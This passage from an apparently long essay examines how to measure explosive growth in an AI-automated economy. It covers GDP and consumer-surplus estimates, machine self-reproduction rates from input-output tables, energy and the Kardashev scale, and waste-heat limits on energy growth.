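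This figure has errors in both directions. The choice was hypothetical, and people may not behave as they say they would. On the other hand, 12 percent refused even $500, and the calculation ignores any value above that. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracking page, *What is generative AI worth?*, put the estimate at $183 billion by July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The growth since March came from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly.

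An increase of $67 billion is about 0.2 percent of American GDP. GDP misses this real benefit, but the benefit is far too small to conceal explosive growth.

Better surveys would not overcome the string-quartet argument either. They correct for the benefit people get when a new good first appears at a price well below what they would have paid. Trammell thinks a perfect survey would fully correct for this if everyone had the same homothetic tastes. But his examples work even if the new good is at first so expensive that nobody buys any. Its introduction then creates no missing benefit to add, and growth still falls as spending moves to the slow-growing good.

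### What Trammell expects, and what he would track

Trammell's central case for a fully automated economy is still extremely fast GDP growth. If robots can make everything, including more robots, output can grow as fast as the robots multiply. He considers growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate a natural central case, based on how fast some animals reproduce. He is very unsure about this, and his middle 50 percent range for peak growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate.

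These figures apply only if machines come to produce everything, or at least good substitutes for everything. He thinks this will probably happen, but gives about a 1 in 3 chance that it won't and that something in fixed supply will permanently hold growth to at most ten times today's rate. Candidates include natural resources, historical artefacts, natural beaches and the human touch. Some of these bottlenecks are rather artificial. For example, a ban on renting out beaches would remove them from GDP and let measured growth take off, but people would be worse off.

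He gives a probability of one-third to outcomes without full automation, and a quarter of the remaining two-thirds, or only about 1 in 6 overall, to full automation without explosive measured growth. Together these give even odds that growth peaks at no more than ten times its present rate, which is about the usual threshold for explosive growth. New goods are just one possible reason for the second outcome.

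Trammell doubts that any single index can replace GDP, and would choose the measure to fit the question. He would track energy to measure how quickly civilisation uses up the resources within its reach. He tentatively thinks real GDP may be quite a good measure of how fast the world seems to be changing, provided that people's spending roughly follows their attention. In that case, it would even be right for GDP to leave out a good that has become so cheap that nobody thinks about it.

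For how well off people are, he prefers a measure he developed with the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, start from the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If a thousand people each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk, the value is $10 million. People with more to live for will pay more, but so will people to whom an extra dollar matters less. Interest rates help to separate these effects, because they show how fast the value of an extra dollar is falling. The result is

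growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + ρ − i

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and i is the interest rate. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones put these at 6.0, 1 and 4.7 percent, which gives growth of 2.3 percent a year. This needs no price index, and it should capture new goods and even unpriced ones such as clean air. On their estimates, lifetime utility has risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas the conventional method gives roughly a doubling.

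Small changes in the inputs greatly change the results. If the correct interest rate is 4 percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in the baseline figures, it fell by 0.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2024, when most Americans got personal computers, the internet and smartphones.

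## The case for tracking how fast machines reproduce themselves

GDP needs prices because the output of different goods grows at different rates, and prices determine how much each good counts. If the output of every good grew at the same rate, any weighting would give the same overall growth rate. Some researchers expect an economy run by robots to come close to this, with factories, power stations and robots all doubling together. They would track how long the machines take to double.

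The self-reproduction rate is the fastest rate at which a stock of machines could grow if everything it made went into making more of it. This assumes that robots can do every job from mining the iron to finishing the lathe, so that firms can build their workers as well as their machines. The rate is also called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

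MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a practical reason for preferring physical growth (growth in manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure) to GDP as an indicator. They think AI could bring so many new kinds of product that GDP growth becomes ambiguous, whereas physical growth is easier to measure. They don't trust share prices either, because AI could raise both the profits investors expect and the interest rates used to discount them.

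Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving, does not convert the forecasts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) into GDP, because the prices used to calculate it would fall exponentially once machines make everything, including more machines. He also thinks physical output better indicates what is at stake, since military power depends on how many weapons a country can build, not on what they cost. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start makes four times as much as its rival.

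### The calculation with one kind of machine

Suppose that an economy has a single kind of machine, which can make copies of itself as well as everything else. Each unit of machinery produces a units of output a year, people reinvest a fraction s of that output, and a fraction δ of the machinery wears out. The stock then grows at

g = sa − δ

In Nordhaus's formula for an economy where capital has replaced all labor and there is no technological progress, the growth rate g is the share of output reinvested times a, the yearly output per dollar of capital, minus the depreciation rate. If $100 of machinery produces $80 of output a year, a is 0.8. With 10 percent depreciation and all output reinvested, g is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7 a year. If people consume half of the output, g is 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3 a year.

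These rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by g. That is about one year with full reinvestment and 2.3 years with half. Halving reinvestment more than doubles the doubling time because depreciation lowers the growth rate by the same amount either way. A continuous rate of 0.3 compounds to 35 percent growth over a year. The usual threshold for explosive growth, 30 percent a year, is a continuous rate of 0.26.

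MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar example in which each automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years. If three-quarters of the factories do so while the rest make other goods, the stock grows by 75 percent every two years and doubles in about two and a half years.

The formula does not require new inventions. In standard growth theory, a rich economy can keep growing only through new ideas, but Binder argues that this limit disappears once the economy can manufacture its workers. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

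### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar use the doubling time of robots to describe how such an economy might develop. They expect AI to automate office work before manual work, and they divide what follows into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. People on a building site or factory floor might wear cameras and microphones and get moment-to-moment advice from AI, which would also plan the work of the whole firm. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs. In their summary, they suggest this could happen within a few years.

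The tenfold figure looks too high. Twice as many manual workers would need more tools, buildings and materials, which are not yet cheap at this stage. The tripling comes from raising average firms to the level of the best, but Binder's own figures imply a much smaller gain. In Part 3 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he notes that an American factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than an average one. He attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could fix, such as poor management. Much of the rest reflects location, pricing and data errors.

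In the second stage, robots and other machines replace human labour. A single robot probably won't be able to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar instead imagine a large array of factories whose machines make parts for other machines, and which together can reproduce the whole array. The most recent doubling in the number of robots in the world took six years. They tentatively estimate a doubling time of about a year with present technology and plenty of AI to direct it, though the final estimate in an appendix to the same note is "a few years". They cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents, each of which doubled in number about every two years when demand was strong.

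The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Small things are generally faster to make, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume and can take in material faster. An engineer commenting on Part 3 of Binder's series estimated this effect for a self-copying machine shop. Making everything five times smaller, along with some other changes, cut his estimated doubling time from about a year to about five weeks.

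Growth would also speed up within the second stage as robots became cheaper. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can produce twice as many and the growth rate doubles. Industries differ greatly in how much they must produce before costs halve. The economy as a whole needs about three doublings of cumulative research spending, which Davidson and Hadshar use as a stand-in for production, while computer chips need only a fifth of a doubling. For robots, they settle on one to five doublings of the robot stock for each halving of cost.

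Suppose the doubling time for robots starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the next three take nine months. After five and a quarter years there are 512 times as many robots, and the number doubles every six or seven weeks. A forecaster who assumed a constant doubling time of one year would have expected fewer than 40 times as many.

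### What living things show is possible

Organisms show how fast machines can reproduce within the laws of physics. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* can double in less than ten minutes and that duckweed plants can double their mass in less than 48 hours. Fruit flies take less than a week to double in ideal conditions, and they have brains, digestive systems and limbs. Davidson and Hadshar consider the fly a better comparison than the bacterium, because a machine that reproduces quickly is of little use if it is too simple to build anything else.

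Trammell draws a comparison with the octopus, which has a large brain and eight dexterous arms, and in some species lays tens of thousands of eggs at once. The lower end of his central case is a millionfold rise in the growth rate. If that means annual percentage growth, 3 percent becomes 3 million percent, and output increases 30,000-fold each year. Output would then double every three and a half weeks, which is no more extreme than Davidson and Hadshar's estimate that the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks.

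These comparisons show that physics allows reproduction at least this fast, but they are much weaker evidence of the speed an industrial economy could reach. A robot factory has to start from ore, whereas a fly larva eats food that already contains complex molecules. The fly also never has to make anything as different from itself as a steel mill. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that small replicators could stop copying themselves on command and start building larger machines, but nobody knows how to make one that does this. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that factories, unlike fruit flies, need planning permission.

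Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolated the fall in robot costs until the number of robots reaches a limit set by the energy of sunlight, about a billion times the number of humanoid robots made so far. Their cautious assumption gives a final doubling time of a few days, and their middle one gives a few hours. The aggressive one gives less than a second, which is absurd and suggests that the extrapolation deserves little weight. They warn that if factories or other equipment get cheaper more slowly than robots do, these could slow the growth of everything else.

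### A calculation with 398 sectors

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) replaces the single machine with the supply chains of the American economy. A toy example shows why this matters. Suppose making one machine a year takes half a tonne of steel and the use of one machine, and making a tonne of steel a year also takes the use of one machine. An economy that makes 100 machines a year then needs 50 tonnes of steel, so it needs 150 machines, 100 to make machines and 50 to make steel. Its 100 new machines add 67 percent to that stock. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, the stock grows by 57 percent a year. If making steel took no machines, it would grow by 90 percent.

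Binder does the same calculation for 398 sectors. He uses input-output tables, in which the government records what each industry buys from every other. For every sector i,

xᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ + dᵢⱼ + g·bᵢⱼ) xⱼ

where xⱼ is the yearly output of sector j. For each unit of that output, aᵢⱼ is the amount of good i that sector j uses up, dᵢⱼ is the amount that replaces worn-out capital, and bᵢⱼ is the stock of good i that it must hold as capital. A sector growing at rate g has to add g times its capital stock every year, which is why g multiplies b. The equations leave nothing for consumption. Only one value of g solves them all with every output positive, and that value is the self-reproduction rate. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain it.

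With free labour and factories running as they do now, the answer is 0.61 a year. Most plants stand idle for much of the week, so Binder also calculates the rate for round-the-clock operation with realistic downtime ("emergency" use, as in wartime), which gives 0.85, and for plants that never stop, which gives 1.38. He then removes the favourable assumptions one at a time:

| Growth rate per year | Current use | Emergency use | Never stopping |
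|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers replace labour, at a cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Buildings and equipment take time to come into use | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The cost of replacing labour has little effect on how fast the economy can double. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost without a break. At $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and earn back its price in six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a $100,000 robot and get somewhat less than six months. But the economy takes more than ten months to double under emergency use, because robots and data centres make up only about 2 percent of output in the mix that grows fastest. Construction and machinery make up 37 percent,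 compared with 6 percent today.

Scarce minerals don't slow growth much either. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two to three times as much mining capital over the first several doublings, and other ores about one and a half times. Together, these increases lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, since making the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves.

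The table probably understates how much giving up fossil fuels would lower the emergency rate. Doubling the capital needed in mining lowers it from 0.79 to 0.70. But when Binder models an economy that runs entirely on electricity, he gets 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Those figures use his projected costs for 2030 and don't account for construction time or consumption.

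Construction time matters because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy keeps growing. The table assumes average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Part 3 gives the logic for a single kind of machine. If new machinery takes τ years to come into use, and nothing wears out, growth solves

g = a·e^(−gτ)

If a is 0.8, the growth rate g is 0.8 with no delay and 0.49 with a delay of one year. If the machines then become ten times as productive and the delay stays the same, g rises only to 1.6, a little over threefold. A delay therefore reduces growth more in an economy that could otherwise grow faster.

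For the last row, Binder uses a standard model of saving, in which growth is

g = (λ − ρ) / θ

where λ is the self-reproduction rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. His figures fit a θ of 1.5 and a ρ of 10 percent a year. If people discounted the future less, they would save more and the economy would grow faster. Binder thinks that competition between firms and countries would push saving up in any case.

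Without consumption, the economy doubles in 1.2 years if plants run at emergency levels and in nine months if they never stop. With consumption, the doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years, or annual growth of 38 and 77 percent, both above the threshold for explosive growth. If factories run as they do today, growth is about 26 percent a year, just below the threshold. Applying the same saving rule to the solar economy's 0.45 also gives about 26 percent, even before accounting for construction delays.

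Part 3 raises the estimates again. Factories without people don't need offices, canteens or payroll departments. Machines can also be flimsier, because in an economy that doubles every year, equipment designed to last 30 years is a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all of its life. Cheap robot labour would also favour older production methods that use more labour and less machinery, some of them dating from 1947. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, although he did not redo the allowance for scarce resources. His estimates of how much flimsier machines could be, and how far cheap labour would replace capital, are fairly speculative.

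### Getting there from today's economy

All of these rates apply once the economy has the right mix of industries. The American economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that robots can suddenly do every job, keeps consumption at today's level, and works out the fastest path to the right mix.

Machinery and metals double within months. Utilities, which supply electricity and are Binder's measure of energy production, take 2.4 years to double under emergency use and 4.3 years if plants keep their present hours. Energy takes longer because it is already a large industry, so there is less spare output to redirect towards it, and because power stations need a lot of capital. If the economy runs round the clock, saves half of its output and takes half a year to bring new capital into use, energy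 production first doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3.

The number of robots grows very differently because it starts from almost nothing. With emergency use and no delays, it passes 20 million in about the fourth year, at least 200 times Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of how many humanoid robots had been made by 2025. Energy output roughly quadruples over the same period. Outside investors could also put money into robots faster than the robots earn it back, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, so early growth in the number of robots may reflect the supply of investment more than self-reproduction. The world still has far too few actual robots to show a self-sustaining loop.

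Energy is also the tightest constraint once the new mix is in place. Binder calculates how long each sector's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything that went into it. With current technology, this takes about 40 days in oil and gas extraction and 30 days in electricity generation, longer than in any other sector, though machine tools come close at 29 days. If solar panels provide all the power, electricity generation takes about 1.6 years, and an economy that depends on those panels cannot grow faster than 0.64 a year. A power system built from cheap panels designed to last a single year might double in ten days to a month, but it would need a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale.

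The main argument for this measure is that prices become unnecessary when everything grows at the same rate. That argument is weaker in the first years of the transition, when energy, metals and robots grow at very different rates and an indicator of explosive growth would be most useful. Binder acknowledges that no single date marks the doubling of the economy during this period, and he falls back on energy as probably the best single proxy for its size.

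### Dollars, full automation and what people value

The input-output tables measure goods in dollars. If each sector made a single uniform good, this would not affect the growth rate, because measuring steel in dollars instead of tonnes would change only the units. But a sector such as machinery contains thousands of different goods, and prices determine how much each contributes to the average. An economy of robot factories would need a different mix of machines from the one Americans buy now. Using tables with 71 sectors instead of 398 lowers the result from 0.79 to 0.71, so averaging matters, but not enough to overturn the conclusion. Averages can still hide a narrow bottleneck, such as the equipment that makes the most advanced chips.

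Full automation is a much larger assumption. Binder says that when economists forecast slow growth, they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He grants that they may be right, but calls this a claim about technology, not economics. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before labour became scarce again. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. However, the argument assumes that the freed workers can do whatever task remains. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum liked the work but thought it showed that an industrial explosion is possible and gave very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, and a self-reproduction rate of 0.6 should not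 be read as a forecast.

The rate doesn't work well as a running indicator either. The latest detailed American tables describe 2017. When Binder applied the calculation to older tables, he found that the rate with free labour had more than halved since 1947, even though Americans became much richer over that period. Firms had replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each unit of output. Used as a measure of economic progress, the rate would have wrongly suggested that the economy was going backwards. The observed doubling time of machines is a better indicator, but it approaches the one implied by the calculated rate only when machines no longer depend on people.

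More machines also don't necessarily make people better off. At the maximum rate nobody consumes anything, and even in Binder's model of the transition, living standards stay fixed while the stock of machines multiplies. He estimates that if half of output goes to people, the economy and the flow of goods and services to them both double every 20 months. But his model supplies more of the same goods in the same proportions, and Trammell's example of food and string quartets shows how quickly people can lose interest in that. Binder could reply that people in poor countries would want more of these goods for a long time. He estimates that bringing the whole world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take over ten times today's physical output.

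New products make machine counts hard to compare over time, as they do GDP. Binder avoids this by holding technology fixed, so a robot in year eight is the same as a robot in year one. In practice, robots would change with every generation, and anyone counting them would have to decide how many old welding arms equal one new humanoid. MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that physical growth is easier to measure in tonnes of steel or watts of power, but a robot is a less stable unit.

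## The case for energy as the measure of scale, and the limit set by waste heat

Binder uses energy as a fallback measure when robots, metals and power stations grow at different rates. Some physicists and astronomers would use it first, because they equate a civilisation's size with the power it commands. The physicist Reiner Kümmel (2024) writes in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* that under the laws of thermodynamics nothing happens without energy conversion, and this includes everything that people or machines do. A watt today is also the same as a watt in 1800, so comparing the two years requires no price index. Trammell, by contrast, would track energy only to see how fast civilisation uses up its resources.

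### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the best-known version of this idea in 1964. He wanted to know what kind of civilisation could send large amounts of information across the galaxy by radio, and he defined three types:

| Type | Power in watts | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| I | 4 × 10¹² | Humanity's energy use in 1964 |
| II | 4 × 10²⁶ | The output of a star |
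| III | 4 × 10³⁷ | The output of a galaxy |

Kardashev calculated that at 1 percent growth a year, humanity would reach Type II in 3,200 years and Type III in 5,800.

The gaps between these types are enormous, so in 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan suggested using decimals. He put Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, which is 2,500 times Kardashev's figure, and Type 1.1 at 10¹⁷. Sagan gave no formula, but his numbers imply

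K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the world's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, which averages out at about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 20 terawatts (TW). The logarithm of that is 13.3, so K is about 0.73. It was 0.58 in 1800 and 0.61 in 1900.

Reaching K = 1.0 would take 500 times as much power as people use now. That would take about 270 years at 2.3 percent growth a year, or 24 years at 30 percent. K is a poor year-to-year indicator because even 30 percent growth raises it by only 0.01 a year, so changes are easier to see in watts.

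Like any measure of inputs, the scale also does not capture gains in efficiency. This matters less to astronomers, because they might detect the heat from a distant civilisation but could not measure its GDP.

### The Earth's energy budget

Sunlight arrives at about 1,360 watts per square metre, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts over the whole disc that the Earth presents to the Sun. Clouds, ice and land reflect about 30 percent of it, and the Earth absorbs the other 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Human energy use is less than 0.02 percent of what the Earth absorbs. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* gives similar figures, with 23 TW of human heat and about 120,000 TW of sunlight.

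Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, even if it first moves a car or runs a computer. The Earth has to radiate this heat to space along with the heat from the Sun, and it can only radiate more by getting warmer. The power that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If people add heat equal to a fraction x of the sunlight absorbed, the surface therefore warms by

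ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the present average of about 288 kelvin (15 °C). For small x, the percentage rise in temperature is about a quarter of the percentage rise in heat. Today's energy use warms the Earth by about 0.01 °C. If x is 1 percent, the warming is 0.7 °C.

Reaching 1 percent would take 60 times today's energy use. The time needed, in years, is ln 60 / ln(1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), uses 2.3 percent, which is roughly the historical rate and gives a convenient tenfold increase each century. Reaching 1 percent takes 180 years at that rate and 16 years at 30 percent. The heat would then average about 2.4 watts per square metre over the whole planet. According to Balbi and Lingam, human-added greenhouse gases now contribute 2.7 watts per square metre, and waste heat contributes 0.04.

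The formula probably understates the eventual warming, because it leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on a forecast for the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C, whereas a climate simulation had given 0.44 to 0.54 °C. But the formula also assumes that the Earth has had time to reach its new temperature. Oceans warm slowly, so if energy use doubled every 2.6 years, temperatures would lag well behind, and fuel and electricity statistics would show the growth much sooner than temperature records.

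Waste heat is already much higher in some places than the global average. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, which draws on a 2009 paper, gives 0.39 watts per square metre for the continental United States and 0.68 for western Europe. If American energy use grew by 30 percent a year from that level, waste heat there would reach 2.4 watts per square metre in about seven years, although winds would carry much of it away.

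### Where researchers put the limit

The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, set the limit at 1 °C of warming, beyond which he expected severe changes in sea level, cloud and rainfall. He calculated that this allowed 2.1 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 317 times the world's energy use in 1972. He counted all the sunlight that reaches the Earth; counting only the sunlight it absorbs would lower the limit by about 30 percent. At 7 percent growth a year, energy use would reach his limit in 82 years, around 2054. But 7 percent was the growth rate of Western energy use, and world energy use has since grown by only about 2.3 percent a year. Under his projection, the world would have used more than 200 TW in 2022, ten times the actual figure.

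The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson returned to the subject in 2008 and, according to Balbi and Lingam, found that energy growth like today's would warm the Earth by about 10 °C over 350 years. Splice Today's *The Other Global Warming* (2009) reports that the only solution he saw was to rethink how people generate energy. In an article carried by Common Dreams (2009), the climate researcher Mark Flanner said that added greenhouse gases had 100 times the effect of waste heat, but agreed that waste heat could catch up in 200 years. At 2.3 percent annual growth, a hundredfold increase does take about 200 years.

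*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) updated von Hoerner's calculations and used 12 °C of warming as the limit because of the effects of heat stress on people and other mammals. Balbi and Lingam consider that limit too high, because simulations that include the ways species depend on one another suggest that rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Balbi and Lingam's second threshold, 42 °C of warming, depends less on the details of life on Earth. It would bring the surface to about 330 kelvin, at which point a planet may start losing its water to space.

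Murphy calculates that if energy use kept growing at 2.3 percent a year, waste heat would raise Earth's average surface temperature to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He uses this result to show that growth in energy use must stop fairly soon by historical standards, though he expects other limits to stop it before the planet gets that hot.

Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, checked Murphy's date against more detailed climate models. In those models, 10 to 21 percent more sunlight is enough to set off a runaway greenhouse effect, and waste heat would reach that level in about 300 years. The simple formula gives only 7 °C of warming for 10 percent more heat, so it greatly underestimates warming when the added heat is this large.

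The table converts each threshold into watts and shows how long energy use would take to grow to that level from today's 20 TW. The rows that give a temperature use the simple formula or von Hoerner's own figure, except for the boiling point and the runaway greenhouse.

| Threshold | Power in watts | Years at 2.3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of absorbed sunlight (0.7 °C) | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 180 | 16 |
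| 1 °C (von Hoerner) | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 205 | 18 |
| 6 °C (Balbi and Lingam) | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 275 | 24 |
| Runaway greenhouse (Abbot and Malani) | 1.2–2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 280–315 | 24–27 |
| 10 °C (Chaisson's projection) | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 300 | 26 |
| 12 °C (Mullan and Haqq-Misra) | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 305 | 27 |
| 42 °C (Balbi and Lingam) | 8.7 × 10¹⁶ | 370 | 32 |
| Boiling point (Murphy) | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 415 | 36 |

The highest threshold is about 200 times the lowest, but at 30 percent annual growth they would be reached only 20 years apart. Disagreement about how much warming people could tolerate therefore has little effect on the date. The growth rate matters far more, and von Hoerner's forecast failed because he got the rate wrong.

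A Type 1.0 civilisation on Sagan's scale, using 10¹⁶ watts, would bring warming close to the 6 °C threshold if it got all that power from fuel and used it on the ground. Balbi and Lingam put the ceiling for an Earth-like planet lower, at a K of 0.85 to 0.9, but this doesn't fit their own heat equation, by which a K of 0.9 (10¹⁵ watts) causes only 0.6 °C of warming. Their ceiling depends on the range of sunlight within which a planet stays habitable. The formula requires that range in watts per square metre, which gives a K of nearly 1.2. Entering it as a multiple of the Earth's sunlight gives about 0.85, so the lower ceiling looks like a mix-up of units.

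### Fuel, sunlight and industry in space

These dates assume that all the energy people use adds heat to the Earth. This is true of fossil fuels and nuclear power, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, note that a typical coal plant gives off two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity. The electricity then turns into heat as well, so each unit of electricity adds three units of heat in total.

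Wind turbines and dams take energy that was already moving through the climate system and would have become heat anyway. Solar panels can add heat because they are darker than most of what they cover. A black panel that turns a fifth of the sunlight it receives into electricity absorbs 5 watts for each watt it supplies, and all 5 end up as heat. A surface that reflected 30 percent of the same sunlight would have absorbed 3.5 watts, so replacing it with the panel adds 1.5 watts of heat, half as much as coal adds per watt supplied. The extra heat would be much smaller over dark ground or water, and could be larger over bright desert sand.

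Solar power is also limited by the area available for panels. In *Galactic-scale energy*, an essay reprinted by Resilience, Murphy estimates that covering all the world's land with panels of 20 percent efficiency would supply about 7,000 TW. That is 350 times today's energy use, and growth of 30 percent a year would reach it in 22 years, slightly before fuel-based growth reached the 6 °C threshold. Even perfectly efficient panels covering the whole planet, oceans included, would only bring K to 1.12.

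Satellites could collect more sunlight and beam the power down, but that light would otherwise have missed the Earth, so using the power on the ground adds heat just as nuclear power does. Abbot and Malani suggest that moving either power generation or industry into space might avoid the problem. Moving industry would work, since a data centre in orbit, for example, would radiate its heat to space and send down only data. Moving only the power stations would avoid the heat lost in generation, but the electricity would still release heat when used on Earth.

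In *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, Harry Jones of NASA distinguishes "limiters", who see unavoidable limits approaching fast, from "growthers", who expect innovation and expansion to continue. Expansion into space could sustain exponential growth for only a surprisingly short time. If energy use grew at Murphy's rate of 2.3 percent a year, humanity would need the entire output of the Sun in about 1,300 years. At 30 percent a year, humanity would reach that point in less than 120 years and need the output of every star in the Milky Way a century later, although light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

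### From a limit on energy to a limit on GDP

A ceiling on energy use limits GDP only if energy intensity, the energy used per unit of real GDP, cannot keep falling. GDP grows at roughly the growth rate of energy use plus the rate at which energy intensity falls. Murphy puts world energy growth at about 2 percent a year and the fall in intensity at about 1 percent, which gives GDP growth of about 3 percent. For GDP to grow by 30 percent a year with constant energy use, intensity would have to fall by 23 percent a year.

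Murphy gives two reasons why the energy used per unit of economic output cannot keep falling. The first is that machines are approaching physical limits. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. He expects efficiency to improve less than tenfold in most uses.

Murphy's second argument covers activities that need few physical resources, such as counselling or trade in fine art. If these make up half of the economy when energy use stops growing, and GDP continues to grow tenfold each century, the physical share falls to 5 percent after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food, energy and materials would then be almost free, even though everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. Murphy finds this absurd, since one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that physical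 goods must keep some minimum share of the economy, and that growth stops once they reach it.

The conclusion doesn't follow for real GDP. Suppose physical goods always take a quarter of spending and their quantity never changes, while the quantity of everything else grows by 4 percent a year. Chain-weighted growth is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 4, or 3 percent a year, and it can continue indefinitely. Physical goods such as food keep their share of spending because their prices rise relative to those of services such as counselling. Growth would fade only if people spent an ever larger share of their income on the scarce physical goods. That might happen with necessities, but it depends on what people want and how easily they can substitute one thing for another, which thermodynamics doesn't determine.

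Abbot and Malani object more broadly that Murphy applies physical arguments to economic output, which isn't a physical quantity. A new pill that prevents dementia could add enormously to GDP and take almost no extra energy to make. Television lets millions watch a play on a single stage. They calculate that if population and energy use stayed constant and output per unit of energy kept improving at its rate since 1965, income per person could still grow by 1.2 percent a year. This is a good answer to the claim that all growth must soon stop, but 1.2 percent is far below explosive growth.

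They also point out that population growth has driven much of the past growth in energy use. If population stayed constant while income and efficiency grew as before, energy use would grow by only 0.53 percent a year and reach the heat limit in 1,500 to 2,000 years. An economy that could manufacture robot workers would not get this delay, because the robots would also use energy.

In their fuller model, the date of the heat limit depends heavily on β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At a β of 1.1 the limit arrives in under 200 years, at 1.0 it takes more than 1,000, and at 0.9 it never arrives. Some of this sensitivity arises because the model fixes the growth of output in advance and makes energy use rise to cover any shortfall in productivity. Energy accounts for only 2 percent of output in the model, so if productivity grows 0.1 points a year more slowly, energy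 use has to grow about 5 points faster. An actual economy would presumably just grow more slowly. The model also allows output to rise without limit as energy per unit of output shrinks towards zero, which is the point in dispute.

Curtis and Lugauer include the damage from heat in a growth model. They find that output can't permanently grow faster than the rate at which heat per unit of output falls, because rising temperatures eventually do enough harm to slow growth to that rate. If heat per unit of output stops falling, growth stops too. Their dates are much less convincing, because the model has waste heat warming the Earth by 1 to 2 °C by 2100, whereas Murphy's equation gives less than 0.1 °C. They adjust the model to reproduce today's average temperature but leave out the natural greenhouse effect, so the model seems to attribute some of that effect's warming to waste heat.

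Waste heat would limit how long explosive growth on Earth could last, but it would not prevent that growth from starting. Suppose that people hold total energy use to 60 times today's level, where waste heat equals 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, and that energy use per unit of output can fall tenfold but no further. World GDP could still grow to 600 times its current size, which would take about 215 years at 3 percent annual growth and 24 years at 30 percent. If energy use per unit of output could fall a thousandfold, growth of 30 percent a year could last 42 years.

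## Does energy use rise with economic output?

Energy use can stand in for output only if the two rise together. Economists describe this link with an elasticity, the percentage by which energy use rises when output rises by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 1, energy intensity (energy use per unit of output) stays constant, so energy use measures growth as well as the dollar value of output does. Between 0 and 1, energy use grows more slowly than output, which is called relative decoupling. Below 0, energy use falls while output grows, which is called absolute decoupling.

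### The long record

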